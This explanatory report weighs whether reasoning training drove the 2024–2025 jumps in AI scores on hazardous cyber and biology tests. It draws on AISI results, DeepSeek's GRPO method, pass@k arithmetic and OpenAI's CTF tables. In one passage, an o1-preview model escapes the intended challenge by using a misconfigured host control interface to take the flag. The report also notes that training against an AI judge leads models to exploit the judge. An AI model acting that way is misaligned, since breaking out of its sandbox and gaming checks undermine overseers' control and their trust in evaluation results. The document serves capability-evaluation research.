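# Reasoning training as the cause of AI's 2024–2025 jumps on hazardous tasks

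## The jumps and the explanations offered for them

Governments and AI companies test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for skills that could help someone do serious harm. Much of this testing covers cyber security, where a model might find and exploit a flaw in software, and biology and chemistry, where it might guide a person through laboratory work that normally takes years of training. Testers usually set hazardous tasks that each stand in for one step towards a harmful act, rather than the act itself. A model might have to break into a deliberately weak computer or work out why a virology experiment failed. Scores on such tasks rose steeply in both areas between late 2024 and the end of 2025. One prominent explanation is that most of the rise came from a single change in how developers train and run their models.

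### What jumped

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, keeps one of the broadest public records. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI grades tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them, which is one to three years for apprentice level and at least ten for expert level. In 2025, it tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task.

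People with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions. Models passed them at the beginning of 2024 and by late 2025 scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher. AISI also sets laboratory troubleshooting questions, which describe a problem with an experiment and ask how to fix it. Human experts scored 44% on the biology troubleshooting questions. A model first beat the experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and the most advanced models now score almost 90% higher than they do. On questions that include a photograph, such as one of a petri dish, models did not overtake the experts until mid-2025.

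Scores have kept climbing since. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. All of these are laboratory results. The UK government's press release for the December 2025 figures, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes those figures as results of controlled tests and states that they do not assess real-world risk.

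### How developers build, run and test a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a model. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts it to predict the next token, or word piece. Testers also use tokens to measure how much a model writes. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training is everything the developer does to the model afterwards. One important post-training tool is reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

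For years those rewards mostly tracked what human raters liked. A newer method rewards answers that can be checked and shown to be right, such as a correct sum or a program that runs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reasoning training applies this method to a model that first writes out a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps between question and answer. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube" and then defends it line by line. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before choosing the coffee.

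Inference is the use of a trained model. Extended inference means letting the model produce many more tokens, or take many more steps, on a single task. The token budget is the maximum number of tokens it may use on one attempt. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. In the loop, the model proposes a command, the software runs it, and the model receives the output before making its next move. People call the model and scaffold together an agent.

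Most cyber tests use one of two formats. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. Each challenge tests one skill more or less in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker must complete many linked steps. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

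A model's score depends on how testers count success. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on one try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so pass@1 and pass@10 scores aren't comparable. Some testers instead report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for example, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Contamination can inflate any of these measures if the model saw the answers in training or looked them up during the test.

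### The common-cause claim

The main official statement that reasoning training, together with extended inference, lies behind the recent gains is in the *International AI Safety Report*'s First Key Update of October 2025, which was written for governments. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) credit the past year's advances primarily to training that teaches step-by-step reasoning and to "inference-time enhancements", "rather than simply training larger models". Later in the update they make a weaker claim, that recent improvements come "in significant part" from these sources. They add that pretraining remains important and that the four largest models yet, measured by the size of the training run, all came out in 2025. Bengio and colleagues also make the weaker claim in the February 2026 edition, where they write that gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra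 computing power at the time of use, while larger initial training runs continue to help.

The October statement is weaker support for a common cause of *hazardous* gains than it first appears, for two reasons. First, its glossary lists scaffolding as an inference-time enhancement, along with clever prompting and taking a majority vote over several answers, so a sceptic who attributes most of the gains to better scaffolds could still agree with the headline sentence. Second, Bengio and colleagues illustrate what reasoning training achieved with mathematical proofs, science questions and programming, then link the same advances to biological and cyber risks. They cite, for instance, a study in which models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, but they do not separate out how much of that performance came from reasoning training. Programming is closely related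 to hacking, but mathematics is much further from virology, so extending the claim to virology needs separate evidence.

People who broadly accept the claim also disagree about whether the training itself or the extra computing power used at inference matters more. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, agrees that progress through ever larger pretraining may be ending. But in the scenario he discusses at most length, the gains from reinforcement learning are small compared with the gains from using more computing power at inference. He points to xAI's Grok 4, which reportedly used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining but did not seem much better as a result. He calls this evidence inconclusive, which seems right for a single model whose training details are mostly private.

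AISI itself is more cautious than either. It attributes AI progress in general to better algorithms, better data and more training compute, with agents recently speeding it up, and it thinks reasoning and scaffolds are probably "interacting".

AISI's dates show that reasoning training cannot explain every jump. Models had already passed the experts on biology questions and written troubleshooting by September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the model that introduced reasoning training to the public. (AISI dates a model by its first release but sometimes tested a later version, so its dates are slightly imprecise, though probably not enough to matter here.) Reasoning training could still explain the long climb above expert level, the cyber gains and the later success with photographs.

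### The rival explanations

Larger pretraining is the most natural alternative explanation, and it looks strongest in biology. Troubleshooting depends on practical knowledge that even virologists consider rare, and a bigger model trained on more text has had more chances to learn it. However, Ord cites reports from leading laboratories that models substantially larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, were only modestly more useful in practice, possibly because high-quality text is running short.

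Unlike many of the other proposed explanations, better scaffolds have been tested in a controlled experiment on hazardous tasks. AISI rewrote one leading model's instructions and improved its tools, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it needed with the original. The 10-point gain is about a quarter of the size of the rise on apprentice-level tasks, but the two figures come from different comparisons, so their ratio doesn't show how much of that rise came from scaffolding. The token saving makes scaffolding's contribution harder still to isolate, because a good scaffold and a large token budget can partly substitute for each other.

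Web browsing could raise scores without improving the model's reasoning. AISI describes a biological design task that once took specialists weeks and might now take days. It attributes the time saved primarily to agentic abilities, such as finding information across many sources without help. Browsing can also contaminate the results, because a model with a search engine may find the answer key.

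Image input explains fewer of the jumps. A model that cannot interpret a photograph will usually fail a question that depends on it, however well the model reasons. The mid-2025 result may therefore owe a lot to better image processing, and a tester would want to see the same models' scores on text-only questions before attributing the result to anything else.

### What would count as evidence

If reasoning training with extended inference is the common cause, scores should jump in models that have it and stay roughly level in models of the same date that lack it. Scores should fall back when a tester takes away the extended inference, for example by cutting the token budget. The same pattern should appear in both hacking and laboratory questions, since a common cause would affect both. The effect should also be larger than that of a bigger pretraining run, a new scaffold, a browser or image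 input alone.

The useful evidence comes from within-generation comparisons, between models of about the same date or between two settings of one model, where the main difference is a single factor. Some developers let users run the same trained model with or without its extended chain of thought (thinking on and thinking off), which is about as tidy a comparison as the public can get. But a model with thinking off has still gone through reasoning training, so the gap between the two settings measures the effect of extended inference and misses any lasting changes the training made to the model.

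AISI has used a cleaner design to study a different risk, political persuasion. Its researchers gave open models of various sizes identical post-training, so that any difference came from scale, and then separately tested post-training aimed at persuasion. Persuasiveness rose with size, and the targeted post-training added more than size did. These results are not evidence about hacking, and the post-training was not reasoning training. A similar experiment could settle whether reasoning training caused the jumps, but outsiders cannot run it on the leading commercial models, whose post-training is proprietary.

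Most headline figures compare different generations of models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Between early 2024 and late 2025, developers introduced reasoning training while also changing the size and data of pretraining, lengthening inference, improving image input and connecting models to more tools. AISI's charts in the *Trends Report* show the best score to date without naming the models, so readers can't tell which results came from reasoning models. Test conditions changed too. The 73% on expert-level tasks in 2026 came from runs of up to 50 million tokens, twenty times the budget AISI allows on its easier challenges. AISI later found that cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months after reasoning models appeared, but much else changed in the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show that reasoning training was the cause.

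It may not be possible to divide the gains cleanly between reasoning training and scaffolding. Suppose a scaffold adds two points to a model without reasoning training and ten points to a model with it. The extra eight points come from the combination, and any formula for dividing them between the two is a convention. AISI's remark about interaction suggests that the real case may be similar. If so, one can only ask whether the gains would have been much smaller without reasoning training.

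### Why the answer matters

A common cause would mean that risks rise together. A developer who improves reasoning to sell a better programming assistant would unintentionally produce a better hacker and a better laboratory adviser too, and a safety team that tests for only one of these would miss the others. A common cause would also weaken rules that use training compute as a proxy for danger. Parts of the EU AI Act apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that might, with 10,000 times more computing power at inference, perform like one trained with 10²⁷. That would be too expensive for a public service, but someone who wanted help with only a few dangerous tasks could afford it. Ord does not conclude that regulators should drop the thresholds,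 since inference gains tend to plateau and the most capable models will probably still be those that use very large amounts of compute. The EU's code of practice for these models also already requires developers to account for inference compute. He suggests that regulators could rely more on direct tests of what a model can do, run with a generous inference budget. EU law would permit this change, but California's would not.

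## How reasoning training works and why it should help with multi-step tasks

The clearest public account of reasoning training comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that released both its method and the resulting models. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, describes a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made it by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, without showing it any human-written examples of reasoning.

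### One training step

Each training step starts with 32 problems. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each one, and because the software picks tokens with some randomness, the attempts differ. A simple program then marks them. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code against test cases, and it ignores how the model got there. (The program also gives a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.)

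The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If n attempts earn rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that the right attempts become slightly more probable and the wrong ones slightly less. It also limits how much any one update can gain by shifting those probabilities, and it penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

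Training reinforces a correct attempt most strongly when correct attempts are rare. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87. But if all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only build on what the model already does at least occasionally.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 of these steps. Its average score for a single attempt at problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised the score to 86.7%. The chains of thought grew much longer, although no reward was tied to length, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common as the model went back over its own work. Some of the improvement came at step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536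 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped. Even in this standard example of reasoning training, better training coincided with longer inference.

Guo and colleagues partly credit pretraining. V3-Base was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which they think let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

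### From answers to actions

DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model the company built with the same method, could not use a search engine or a calculator. It was also not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, because software engineering tests run so slowly that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on them. A hacking agent depends on tools and does a lot of programming, so the published R1 method explains gains in answering hard questions better than gains in hacking, which probably also needed training on actions.

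The algorithm needs little change for multi-step tasks. Each attempt is now a whole run, in which the agent repeatedly issues commands and reads their outputs, instead of a single answer. The reward depends on how the run ends, and a successful run makes all the choices in it more probable, including the early ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a small open model this way on 200 questions, with a search tool, eight runs per question and a reward only for a correct final answer. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality.

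This kind of training suits CTF challenges much better than laboratory troubleshooting, because a program can check a flag instantly, while checking whether a suggestion would rescue a failed virology experiment requires asking an expert or repeating the experiment. A developer could use another model as the judge, but Guo and colleagues found that long training against such a judge tends to produce answers that exploit its weaknesses. The developer could instead train on written questions with known answers, or hope that skills learned from mathematics and code carry over, though they may not. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training tasks and still switch to a brittle substitute on harder, unfamiliar ones. These differences are a reason to expect reasoning training to help more with hacking than with biology.

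### Why small gains can look like jumps

If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. If training teaches the model to notice and repair half of its errors, each step works 90% of the time and the whole task 35% of the time. If it repairs three quarters of its errors, the figures are 95% and 60%. A test of single steps would then show a modest rise from 80% to 95%, while a test of whole tasks would show the success rate rising more than fivefold.

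| Errors repaired | Success per step | 10 steps, one attempt | 10 steps, at least once in 12 attempts | 32 steps, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% | 74% | 0.08% |
| Half | 90% | 35% | 99% | 3% |
| Three quarters | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% | 19% |

The number of attempts changes how big the jump looks. With one attempt, repairing half the errors more than triples the score on the ten-step task. With 12 independent attempts, the score rises only from 74% to 99%, because the weaker model was already succeeding at least once on most tasks. The last column uses 32 steps, the length of one of AISI's cyber ranges, at which the weakest model would appear to have no ability.

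*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model can finish about ln s / ln p steps with success rate s. For a success rate of 50%, that is 3 steps when p is 80%, 7 when it is 90%, 14 when it is 95% and 69 when it is 99%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so the length of task a model can complete can grow exponentially even while its progress on short tests seems to be slowing.

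### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The example assumes that every step is equally reliable, but Sinha and colleagues showed that this is false even for a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on.

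Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history, the models made more errors later, and making the models bigger didn't fix this. But for Qwen3 models with reasoning training and thinking turned on, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

This is fairly direct evidence that reasoning training helps with long tasks, but there is another possible explanation. The software removes earlier chains of thought from the history, which may help the model treat each turn afresh. Models without reasoning training also did better when the researchers deleted earlier turns. In a second comparison, models had to add up many numbers in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps when it had to answer directly, whereas R1 managed more than 100. But models without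 reasoning training also improve a great deal when they can write out their working, so training can't explain the whole gap.

Real tasks break the assumptions in other ways. Steps differ in difficulty, and one very hard step can decide the result no matter how reliable the others are. Some mistakes cannot be repaired, and others give no sign that anything has gone wrong.

The assumption of independent attempts is probably the least realistic. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. When a model attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. If a model lacks knowledge that the task requires, trying again won't help much. In the extreme case, a model that always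 solves 11% of tasks and never solves the others still scores 11% after 12 attempts, rather than the 74% expected if attempts were independent.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies the same reasoning to time instead of steps. He used METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cyber security and machine learning, with length again in human time. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

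S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its half-life, the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also links the time horizons at different success rates p and q:

T(p) / T(q) = ln p / ln q

An agent's horizon at 80% success should therefore be about a third of its horizon at 50%, and its horizon at 99% about one seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The ratio is 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.32, but Ord considers that close enough given the noise in the data. If reasoning training makes each step more reliable, it lengthens the half-life. In the ten-step example, the half-life grows from about 3 steps to 7 and then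 14.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord no longer believes that the failure rate is constant. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve has an extra shape parameter, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Hamilton estimated it at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. On these figures, agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

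The shape of the curves hardly changed as models improved over the years. Almost all the progress came from a lower failure rate at every point in the task. That fits the idea that training made each step more reliable, but the curves can't show whether models made fewer errors or repaired more of them.

Zhao argues that curves like these can't even show that failure rates decline within a task. If every task has its own constant failure rate, high for hard tasks and low for easy ones, the successes on very long tasks will come mostly from the easy ones. The combined curve will then flatten out as if the agent became less likely to fail as it worked, a possibility Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and when Zhao analysed them, no model showed clear evidence of a declining rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate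 appeared to rise, as it would if errors compounded. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. Given these uncertainties, the half-life formula seems reasonable as a rule of thumb near the 50% horizon but unreliable for predicting when an agent will succeed 99% of the time.

### Does the training add ability?

Everything so far is compatible with the view that reasoning training only makes a model more consistent at solving problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models a very large number of attempts at each problem. They reasoned that if training adds ability, the trained model should still be ahead on pass@k when k is large, because it can solve problems that the base model (the same model before reinforcement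 learning) never solves.

They compared trained models with their starting points in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won easily on one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The results for one 7-billion-parameter model on a held-out set of competition mathematics problems show the pattern:

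| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's result. The researchers read its chains of thought for the hardest problems it had solved in another test, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25.

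The evidence that training adds little at high k is stronger than the evidence that it takes ability away. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms on this model, and three matched or slightly exceeded the base model at pass@256. The clear drop in the table came with longer training. They studied fairly small open models, and they suggest that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts and receives feedback over many turns, might give a different result.

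Zhang, Neubig and Yue's *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) probably offers the best explanation of the conflicting findings. Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so the researchers built tiny models of 100 million parameters and controlled all the data. They pretrained the models on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

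On problems of 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems longer than any in pretraining, by 42% in the best case. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence". The advantage formula helps explain why this range matters, because if a problem is far too hard, every attempt fails and there is nothing to reinforce.

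Several later experiments on ordinary language models fit this account. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains, because too much practice on problems that a model already solves narrows the range of its answers. Among the problems that the model couldn't solve at the start, a "non-trivial fraction" became solvable. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard GRPO training lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't, so the total stayed nearly the same even though the set of solvable problems changed considerably.

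*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both pass@1 and pass@256 on three model families. But its method includes guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the model's limit. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger one, so this result doesn't contradict them.

Training on actions is the case most relevant to hacking, but the evidence on it is thin. Zhai and colleagues trained an agent to search, then gave it and the base model 64 runs at each of 100 new questions that required searches in sequence. The trained agent solved 81 questions at least once, and the base model solved 77. The gap widened with more runs, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do. However, the trained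 agent gained only five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. It also did slightly worse than the base model on a single run. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because a copy of the model that learned from expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved only 73.

Researchers have also looked for signs of new abilities in the models' internals, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed what a model wrote but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic. Both findings could be true, since they concern different parts of a model's workings.

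*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still under debate. In its experiments, making the base model choose its most likely answers more often did not consistently reproduce RL's gain on AIME. The trained model wrote "wait" 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, which is consistent with the idea that training teaches models to check their work.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Training mostly makes existing ability reliable, and it can add some new ability just beyond the model's previous limit. It is also hard to show that a model could never solve a problem before training. A model with a 0.2% chance of success on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so a problem that looks newly solvable may be one the model could already solve on rare occasions.

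### What the dispute means for hazardous tasks

Even if reasoning training only makes models more reliable, it could still have caused the jumps. Success rates such as AISI's measure the share of attempts that work, and both camps agree that reasoning training raises this share. In that case, though, pretraining would explain more of the improvement, because it would have supplied the ability that reasoning training made reliable.

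It would also mean that earlier models were more dangerous than their average scores suggested. An attacker who can practise in private, and can tell at once whether an exploit has worked, may need only one success. With a 1% chance per attempt, 69 independent attempts give even odds of at least one success, and with a 10% chance, about 7 do. For this attacker, reasoning training mainly reduces the number of attempts needed.

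Other attackers can't keep trying, so what matters for them is success on the first attempt. A failed intrusion may alert the defender. A failed experiment uses up time and materials, and a novice with 256 different suggestions for fixing it can't easily tell which one is good.

On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability becomes less clear. With 80% success per step, a model would need about 875 independent attempts to have even odds of completing a 32-step attack once. With 95% per step, it would need three or four. For a defender, this improvement is a new capability, even if the model could already do each step some of the time.

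The dispute matters most for predicting what a model will be able to do after further training. If Yue and colleagues are right, a tester could give the base model hundreds of attempts at a hazardous task and treat the result as a rough ceiling on what the trained model could do. If training instead adds ability at the edge of the model's competence, that estimate would be too low, and repeated rounds of training could keep increasing the model's ability as harder problems come within reach.

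Zhang and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on small amounts of pretraining data. Reinforcement learning failed to carry skills over to a new type of word problem when examples of it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded when they made up 1%. If large models behave similarly, a developer who filters most of the dangerous biology out of the pretraining data might still leave enough for reasoning training to build on. This is speculative, since the experiments used tiny models doing arithmetic, but it would be worth testing.

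## Exploitation tests from GPT-4o to o3 and after

If reasoning training helps with any hazardous task, it should help with hacking challenges. OpenAI reports results on such challenges in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. These results are useful because they cover both GPT-4o, which came out before OpenAI's reasoning models and had no reasoning training, and a series of reasoning models from o1-preview onwards.

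### The scores

OpenAI uses capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from hacking competitions. The model works in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. An in-house expert sorted the challenges by whether they need high-school, collegiate or professional skills. A collegiate or professional challenge must involve at least two linked exploitation steps and require more than copying a textbook example.

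GPT-4o's scores come from the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Those for o1-preview and o1 come from two cards, both titled *OpenAI o1 System Card*, which OpenAI published in September and December 2024. The rest come from OpenAI's o3-mini card, its deep research card and the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. OpenAI published the last of these on 16 April 2025, but its web copy is wrongly dated 1 March 2024, which would put o3 before o1. Deep research is a research assistant that OpenAI built on an early version of o3.

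| Model | Released | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | May 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| o1-preview, final version | September 2024 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% |
| o1-preview, re-run in December | September 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
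| o1 | December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 61% | 21% | 21% |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 82% | 55% | 47% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% |

The scores are pass@12, or pass@10 for GPT-4o, and none of the models could browse the web. The table leaves out GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, because it is mainly relevant to pretraining.

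The biggest jump came months after reasoning training first appeared. The final o1-preview did much better than GPT-4o on high-school challenges but solved no collegiate ones, and o1, released three months later, did no better. Scores on the two harder levels more than doubled between o3-mini and deep research, which came out within about a month of each other. These dates don't fit a simple version of the common-cause claim, in which scores jump as soon as a model has reasoning training.

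### How far to trust the series

OpenAI changed the test over time, so some of the differences between rows come from the test rather than the models. GPT-4o had 10 attempts at each of 172 challenges and could use its tools up to 30 times per attempt. The o1 models and o3-mini had 12 attempts at each of "over a hundred" challenges, with up to 60 rounds of tool use.

If attempts at a task are independent, going from 10 to 12 can raise the chance of solving it by at most 7 percentage points, whatever the task's difficulty. The effect of doubling the allowance of tool use is harder to assess, because more tool use is itself a form of extended inference and OpenAI did not report a GPT-4o score with 60 rounds.

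From deep research onwards, OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one complete run). If this means it chose the 12 most favourable of the 16 runs, the score is effectively pass@16 and could be up to about 11 points higher as a result. OpenAI also mentions no limit on tool use in its descriptions of these later tests, so the newer models may have had longer runs.

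OpenAI also repaired some broken challenges, less than 10% of the set, and results from o3-mini onwards include these repairs. Even if every repaired challenge went from unsolved to solved, the score across the whole set would rise by less than 10 percentage points. The effect on a single level could be larger, especially the collegiate level, which has far fewer challenges than the professional one. In the deep research card, OpenAI warns that its older scores for GPT-4o and o1 might be too low because they come from earlier versions of the set.

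OpenAI's repeated scoring of o1-preview best shows how much the test conditions matter. The final version solved 0% of collegiate challenges in September and 25% in December, after OpenAI had updated its methodology. The change in testing moved the score by more than the gap between o1-preview's December score and o3-mini's. GPT-4o's 0% might well have risen too, so the early rows can't show precisely how much the first reasoning models improved.

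OpenAI writes in the deep research card that deep research scored "nearly 3x higher than o1" on collegiate challenges without browsing, but 55% is 4.2 times o1's published 13%. The text of the card doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have named the wrong model, since 55% is 2.6 times o3-mini's 21%, or it may have used a later run in which o1 scored nearer 20%. Both explanations are guesses, but in either case the lower ratio is probably closer to the true improvement, given how much o1-preview gained from a re-run.

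The comparison between o3-mini and the o3-class models holds despite these problems. All of the results postdate the repairs, and all of the models nominally had 12 attempts. On the collegiate tests, o4-mini scored 34 points higher than o3-mini and o3 scored 47 points higher, well above the 11 points that a generous way of counting attempts could add. Longer runs could still explain the gains, but they are part of the hypothesis, so they don't invalidate the comparison.

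### Better plans, poor execution

OpenAI's notes on how the models failed suggest why the first reasoning models gained so little. GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code. But it often failed to change its strategy when it didn't work, missed an insight the challenge required, or carried out its plan badly. It sometimes printed files so large that they filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

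OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than GPT-4o at breaking a task into parts, working out which strategies might succeed and revising plans that had failed. It describes planning and backtracking as long-standing bottlenecks for AI in offensive security. However, the models still sometimes had good insights but acted on them poorly, and sometimes stuck with a failing strategy. OpenAI reports the same weaknesses in the o1 system card.

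One incident shows both the new flexibility and a problem with the scores. A bug stopped the target machine in one challenge from starting. While investigating why it couldn't connect, an o1-preview model without the final safety training found a misconfigured control interface on the computer running the test and used it to obtain the flag without solving the intended problem. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and o1-mini found were more ordinary shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen, which OpenAI gives as one reason the models did better on professional challenges than on collegiate ones. A flag shows that the model got in somehow, which is what matters to an attacker, but not that it has the skill the challenge was meant to test.

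The comparison between o1-preview and o1 also suggests that reasoning wasn't the main limit. OpenAI attributes o1's lower scores largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. A hacking agent must repeatedly issue commands in the format its scaffold expects, and being slightly worse at this can outweigh the benefit of better plans. METR had similar trouble getting the first reasoning models to use tools properly.

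### An outside test of o1

In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint evaluation of o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Unlike OpenAI in its series, they ran the same tests on several models at about the same time, including two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released before it had a reasoning model. The American half of the evaluation used Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF challenges from professional-level competitions. Every model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt.

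| Model | Reasoning training | Solved at least once in 10 attempts | Average success on one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 27.5% | 21.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | No | 32.5% | 26.2% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 35.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | No | 35.0% | 29.8% |
| o1 | Yes | 45.0% | 34.5% |

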